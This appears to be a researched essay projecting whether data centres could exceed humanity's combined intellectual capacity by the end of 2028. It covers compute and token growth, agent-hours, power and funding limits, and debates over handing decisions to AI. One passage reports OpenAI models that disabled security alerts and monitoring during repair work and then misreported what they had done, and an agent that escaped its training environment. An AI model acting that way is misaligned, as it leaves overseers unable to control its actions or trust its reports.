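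*AI as Normal Technology* also predicts slow adoption. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors, because owners first had to rearrange buildings designed around a single steam engine. In slides for a talk on the paper, Narayanan emphasises the gap between a good model and a useful product. The blogger dkalish explains in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* that if capability does not automatically bring power, safety depends mainly on institutions, incentives and regulation.

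*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI just another technology. Competition may also push companies and armies to give AI access faster than is prudent. The evidence so far is mixed. Danish payrolls and Altman's own second thoughts fit the view that change will be slow, while Anthropic's revenue does not. Controls have failed at OpenAI. Huxiu reports that in October two of its models, asked to help repair systems, wrongly switched off security alerts and monitoring, then gave inaccurate accounts of what they had done. In September an OpenAI agent escaped from the closed environment where it was being trained. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models, roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope, but only after the escape.

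People can also give up control without deciding to. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that AI systems can in effect make decisions even when humans keep the final say, because the systems set out the options. For example, a loan officer who approves whatever the scoring model recommends has the formal authority to decide but hardly ever uses it.

### The dispute over handing over decisions

In November 2026 AI leaders argued in public about whether people should deliberately hand over some decisions to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to pass authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases think it should. They argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer, insisting on human drivers leads to more deaths, and that the same could one day apply to medicine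 or disaster planning. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that society should not accept a "handover", and Altman said he wanted people to keep agency over the future.

Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender free will. He wrote in a post that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He opposed letting AI govern, but thought it clearly desirable in many cases for AI to drive cars or design cancer drugs. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while doing nothing different in their products (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, agreed with that criticism (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*).

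Amodei's distinction between tasks and government is useful but hard to maintain. Deciding which patients get a scarce drug, for example, is a hospital task that also raises a question of justice for everyone on the waiting list. The more such tasks AI does, the fewer decisions are left to the people who nominally govern.

### From more capacity to more influence

Holding most of the world's intellectual capacity would give data centres most of the world's influence only if that capacity were used in ways that affect people. A lot of it isn't, because the chips are idle, training a model or reformatting spreadsheets. Influence also depends only loosely on intellect. The recommendation systems on Meta's chips would fail almost any test of reasoning, yet they affect what billions of people read.

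The capacity would also need to serve a single aim to bring more power. When two companies in a lawsuit each use a thousand agents, most of the effort cancels out. Data centres serve rival laboratories, rival governments and, through OpenAI's products alone, about a billion users, so their total capacity is as divided as humanity's. A single aim is much more plausible when the capacity has one owner, or consists of copies of one model that share the same flaw. A company with a tenth of the world's computing capacity and one aim could have more influence than a far larger total split among millions of aims.

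Agents also need the means to act, such as bank accounts, passwords, legal authority or control of machines. Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong argument here, since people grant nearly all of this access and can limit it. But an agent without passwords is of little use to a business, so every firm that wants the output has a reason to grant more access.

Finally, people would have to be unable or unwilling to take that access back. For most systems, they seem unlikely to be unable to by the end of 2028, because data centres are large buildings that depend on power lines, repairs and the law of the country they stand in. It is easier to imagine people being unwilling. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and a company whose rivals kept working might not pause a second time. A hospital that had relied on AI diagnosis for ten years, and had stopped training doctors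 to work without it, could not switch the system off quickly, even with clear legal authority to do so.

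## Which measures could cross by the end of 2028?

As of December 2026, Altman's deadline is just over two years away. A quantity that grows 2.6-fold a year grows nearly sevenfold in two years, and one that grows tenfold a year grows a hundredfold. Data centres will therefore probably pass the human total in time on measures where they are already close to it, but ordinary growth in hardware won't close a hundredfold gap.

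### Growth rates

| Quantity | Change per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of newly sold AI chips | 2.5-fold | Since 2024 |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold to date | 2.6-fold | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 |
| Capacity to run agents | 4.6-fold | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 |
| Tokens processed worldwide | About 10-fold | Year to spring 2026 |
| Leading developers' revenue | 5-fold | Recent trend, as of October 2026 |
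| Price of a given level of AI performance | Down 13-fold | Three years to autumn 2026 |

The 2.5-fold figure is the annual growth in sales. Epoch AI found that sales had grown about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived. The installed total is the sum of all sales to date, so if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will eventually grow at that rate too. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant, and Nvidia had not booked any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. By contrast, Broadcom, which produces Google's chips, doubled the computing power it shipped between its second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

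The fall in price is harder to measure. Stewart reports that David Roodman and Luke Emberson, who made the 13-fold estimate at Epoch AI, found AI getting cheaper four times as fast as DNA sequencing did and 18 times as fast as lithium batteries. *The Price of Progress* (2025) put the decline at five- to tenfold a year for frontier models on several kinds of benchmark. But *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compared 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that prices, adjusted for quality, only roughly halved in a year. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell.

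These findings can all be right. A customer satisfied with last year's performance may get it for a thirteenth of the price, while one who keeps switching to newer models that reason for longer pays as much per task as before.

### Why agent capacity grew faster than computing power

The 4.6-fold figure comes from the Inference Performance Index. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) uses this index to compare chips on memory and networking as well as arithmetic speed. A fair comparison has to use the same workload, because the same hardware can serve a few users quickly or many users slowly. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) gives test results for a rack of Rubin chips. With five requests at a time, each user received about 161 tokens a second. With 1,536 requests at a time, the rack generated 60 times as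 many tokens in total, but each user received 32 a second, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token.

For the agent work Li modelled, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 but only 2.5 times its 8-bit arithmetic speed. Part of the gain comes from the connections between chips. GB300s linked in groups of 72 have about 1.9 times the capacity per chip of similar chips linked in groups of eight.

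A GB300 therefore adds ten times as much agent capacity as H100s with the same total arithmetic speed. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 60% of the world's computing power was in H100s in mid-2025 and 40% in GB300s, and that every chip added over the next year was a GB300:

mid-2025: 60 × 1 + 40 × 10 = 460 units of agent capacity

mid-2026: 60 × 1 + 200 × 10 = 2,060 units of agent capacity

Computing power grows 2.6-fold, from 100 to 260, and agent capacity grows 4.5-fold. The next year, computing power again grows 2.6-fold, but agent capacity grows only threefold because most of the computing power is by then in GB300s. Li expects actual growth to slow as well. A new generation of chips with another large jump in memory or networking could delay the slowdown.

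### Projections to the end of 2028

About 30 million H100-equivalents had been sold by mid-2026. If the total keeps growing 2.6-fold a year:

30 million × 2.6^2.5 = about 330 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028

The projection would be only 264 million H100-equivalents if it started from the lower count that The Decoder reported in January 2026, but Epoch AI has since raised that count. At 8-bit precision and 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, 330 million H100-equivalents would have 8% of the computing capacity of all human brains, and data centres would overtake humanity in 2031. At 16-bit precision, the share would be 4% and data centres would overtake humanity in 2032.

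Data centres would overtake humanity by the end of 2028 if a human brain is equivalent to less than about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is under a tenth of Carlsmith's central figure but well inside his range. At 5 × 10^13, the value that would reconcile Epoch AI's two estimates of how many workers OpenAI's chips could match, they would do so in mid-2028. At 10^14, the date depends heavily on how fast computing power grows. It is spring 2029 at 2.6-fold a year, summer 2028 at the 3.4-fold rate that Epoch AI was using in May 2026, and spring 2030 if computing power only doubles each year.

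Li and Bye's estimate of working hours stops at the end of 2027, when the chips shipped since 2025 could supply 140 million to 720 million full-time equivalents on frontier models. Another year of 2.6-fold growth would raise that to between 360 million and 1.9 billion, compared with about 1 billion knowledge workers. With 4.6-fold growth it would be 640 million to 3.3 billion, but the gain from replacing old chips should be mostly over by then. If only 44% of the hardware runs agents, as at OpenAI in 2025, 2.6-fold growth would give 160 million to 820 million by the end of 2028, still fewer than the number of knowledge workers.

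Epoch AI cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that all providers process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 440 trillion a day. If models generate 25% of these, they produce 110 trillion a day. If they generate one token for every 25 they take as input, as in one of Epoch AI's examples of agent work, they produce 17 trillion a day. Even starting from the lower figure, generated tokens would exceed human speech and writing by spring 2028 if they grew 3.4-fold a year.

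Customer spending starts much further from crossing. If the leading developers' revenue grew fivefold each year, it would rise from roughly $200 billion at the end of 2026 to $5 trillion at the end of 2028, about a sixth of what people earn for intellectual work.

| Measure | Human total | Data centres at the end of 2028 | Projected crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processed tokens, against speech and writing | 176 trillion a day | Far above | Already crossed, by May 2026 |
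| Generated tokens, against speech and writing | 176 trillion a day | At least 400 trillion a day | Summer 2026 to spring 2028 |
| Generated tokens, against all thought | 1,300–4,000 trillion a day | At least 400 trillion a day | 2027 to 2030 |
| Computing power, 10^13 FLOP/s per brain | 42 million H100-equivalents | 330 million | Late 2026 |
| Computing power, 10^14 FLOP/s per brain | 420 million H100-equivalents | 330 million | Spring 2029 |
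| Computing power, 10^15 FLOP/s per brain | 4.2 billion H100-equivalents | 330 million | 2031 |
| Agents' hours on frontier models, against knowledge workers | 1 billion full-time equivalents | 360 million–1.9 billion | 2028 to 2030 |
| Agents' hours on frontier models, against everyone in work | 3.6 billion full-time equivalents | 360 million–1.9 billion | 2029 to 2031 |
| Agents' hours on DeepSeek V4 Pro, against everyone in work | 3.6 billion full-time equivalents | 21 billion | 2027 |
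| Customer spending, against pay for intellectual work | $30 trillion a year | $5 trillion a year | 2030 |

The token rows use growth rates from 3.4-fold to tenfold a year, and the rows for agents' hours assume that every chip runs agents. All the dates depend on present growth continuing, so those after 2028 are much less reliable than the earlier ones.

There is no broad measure of task coverage to extrapolate, but two narrower measures, both limited to self-contained tasks, are rising quickly. The best agent's score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to about 42% in November 2026. If the ratio of successes to failures keeps improving at the same rate, the score will pass 50% early in 2027 and 90% by the autumn. METR's time horizon is about 40 hours and doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach nearly 5,000 hours by the end of 2028, or about two and a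 half years of one person's full-time work.

Hours and coverage can also go into one calculation. Let M be the agents' hours, H the hours of knowledge workers, and c the share of intellectual work that agents can do, weighted by the hours people spend on it. Agents spend all their time on the tasks they can do, where people spend c × H hours, so across all tasks:

data centres' share = c × M ÷ (M + c × H)

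With the 1.9 billion full-time equivalents at the top of the range, agents would need to be able to do 68% of intellectual work to hold more than half of total capacity. With 820 million, which leaves room for training, they would hold only 45% even if they could do all of it. Both figures treat an agent's hour as worth the same as a person's. If an agent's hour were worth two of a person's, 820 million would be enough with 72% coverage. DeepSeek V4 Pro could supply enough hours to need only 51% coverage, but a cheap model may take longer than a frontier one to reach that level.

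### Memory, power and money

Chip production depends on high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor dies. They could buy many more dies by outbidding phone makers and others, but getting more memory and packaging would require new factories. Packaging capacity nearly doubled during 2025. Computing power grew faster than that, so some of its growth had to come from better chips.

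Memory makers have been slow to expand. Altman told Collison in October that "the invisible hand is failing right now", and explained that manufacturers remember nearly going bankrupt after building too many factories (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will point its robots at building data centres*). The blogger Alderson notes that the Korean memory maker SK Hynix has ordered $8 billion of chip-making machines, but doubts that they will be in use for another couple of years. That would leave new factories little time to make a difference before Altman's deadline. Alderson expects 18 to 24 months of shortages because demand grows exponentially while supply grows roughly in a straight line. Epoch AI's sales figures do not support the claim about supply, since the amount of new computing power has been doubling every nine months.

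Power may be a tighter limit. At the 1,500 watts per H100-equivalent that Epoch AI's figures imply for 2025, 330 million H100-equivalents would need about 490 gigawatts, roughly the average electricity consumption of the United States. If better chips halved that, the total would still be about 245 gigawatts, eight times what all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 need. If the United States kept its 72% share of new AI computing power, its AI data centres would use more than a third as much electricity as the whole country does now. Building that much supply in two years looks very difficult. If power limits growth, the crossings that depend on hardware will come later than in the table.

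Local opposition adds to the difficulty, since seven in ten Americans don't want an AI data centre near them. Companies can build elsewhere, but a refused permit still delays them, and little time remains before 2029. Altman's longer-term answer is to have robots build chip factories, power equipment and data centres. He says such "self-replicating data centers" are within grasp but expects them to relieve the shortage only "over a long period of time".

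Money also limits the growth of computing power. If AI companies spend $1 trillion on computing in 2026 and its price falls by a third each year, spending would have to reach about $1.7 trillion in 2027 and $2.8 trillion in 2028 for sales of computing power to keep growing 2.5-fold a year. The 2028 figure is more than 2% of the world's output. Stewart reports that spending by the large technology companies that Epoch AI tracks rose from $140.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026. That is an annual rate of about 50%, below the 67% needed in this example, but one quarter is too little evidence to establish a trend.

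According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, draw on savings or find outside investors. Epoch AI concludes that speeding up chip production from here would require "dramatic economic changes".

A single company's computing capacity can grow faster than the world's for a while. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But when a company grows by renting chips that someone else would have used, the world's total capacity doesn't increase.

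Developers also have to order computing early. Ojha's *The Compute Crunch* quotes Amodei as saying that a data centre takes a year or two to build, so Anthropic must decide what to order before it knows its revenue. If it assumed that revenue would keep growing tenfold a year, it would have to order enough computing for $1 trillion in annual sales by the end of 2027. Most of the hardware running at the end of 2028 therefore depends on decisions that companies make in 2026 and 2027.

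Governments could slow the build-out through planning rules, taxes or limits on electricity use. Export controls affect where chips go more directly than how many exist. Altman and Brockman's proposed cap on capability could limit task coverage by keeping AI out of the most difficult work.

### When demand outruns supply

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them, for a model of fixed size, was growing 3.4-fold. It used software engineers as an example of how much further demand could rise. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. If models write one token for every 25 they read, that is about a million generated tokens per employee per day. Some of Apple's engineers may spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough to generate 25 million with the open model Kimi K2.6. If every software engineer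 who uses AI daily used it as heavily as Meta's or Apple's staff, they would need between 10 trillion and 350 trillion generated tokens a day. The upper figure is about twice what humanity says and writes in a day.

There were already signs of a computing shortage in spring 2026. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that Anthropic made subscribers' usage limits run out faster at peak hours, and that OpenAI began shutting down its video generator, Sora, while four million developers a week were using its programming assistant.

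A shortage keeps chips busy, so their output moves closer to their capacity. But token volumes then can't keep growing tenfold unless each token takes less compute. Google's developer traffic doubled between April and October 2026, an annual rate of about fourfold, which is much closer to the growth in supply. Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of frontier models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. That would put more agents to work but lower their average quality, so data centres could overtake humanity sooner in hours worked but later in difficult work.

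Better software can get more output from the same chips. Nexithon Technologies describes a test in which the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius ran 512 programming sessions on eight Nvidia chips. Adding shared storage for the sessions' caches raised output per chip 3.7-fold. Without it, 60% of the work of reading prompts was repeated processing of the same text. WEKA sells such storage, so the test probably shows a favourable case. In speculative decoding, another common technique, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large one checks them together. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output 1.6- to 2-fold, but most providers probably use it already, so much of that gain has already been made.

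Improvements to the models matter more than hardware growth. If the cost of a fixed level of performance keeps falling 13-fold a year, work that costs $1,000 in December 2026 will cost about $6 in December 2028. Data centres could then run a very large number of agents as good as today's best, even if hardware growth stalled. Results on the Remote Labor Index and on Epoch AI's own tasks suggest that today's best models can't do most intellectual work. If they could, running that many agents might be enough for Altman's forecast to come true.

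### Forecasts of what AI will be able to do

Altman's claim was conditional on superintelligence arriving, so forecasts of ability matter as well as forecasts of hardware. OpenAI set targets of an AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its researchers are using agents more. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, measures that use by its value at API prices. Monthly doubling would mean about 4,000-fold growth in a year, so it can't last long, and heavier use does not show that the agents can do research alone. In October 2026, Epoch AI's InnovationEval benchmark tested whether frontier models could automate AI research, and Stewart's short answer is "not yet".

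If OpenAI met its March 2028 target for an automated researcher, nine months would remain before Altman's deadline. Data centres take too long to build for the researcher to add many in that time, but it could make models cheaper to run. At the recent rate, the cost of a given level of performance falls nearly sevenfold in nine months, and a faster decline would soon let the same chips run more copies.

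Other forecasters mostly describe something weaker or later than Altman's claim requires. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2028, but human-level intelligence falls short of superintelligence. In New Delhi, Hassabis gave five years as his upper limit for AGI, which would allow it to arrive as late as 2031.

Elon Musk has made the forecast most like Altman's. In March 2024 he wrote on X that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he moved the first date to the end of 2026 or 2027 and the second to 2030 or 2031. Like Altman, he gave no measure of combined intelligence, and his company xAI was also building large data centres. The second date is close to when data centres would pass humanity in computing power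 at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, though there is no sign that he arrived at it that way.

Frontier AI does not seem to have reached the plateau that Dean Ball heard sceptics predict at the New Delhi summit in 2026. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and Stewart reports that this was above the trend for earlier reasoning models. The sceptics also said that small models were catching up. This is partly true, since smaller models soon match the previous year's best, but it makes large numbers of capable agents more likely.

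Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow adoption holds up better because it does not require models to stop improving. Slow adoption would delay crossings in spending and work done. It would delay crossings much less in measures of potential, such as computing power or the hours agents could work, unless weak sales led investors to stop paying for chips.
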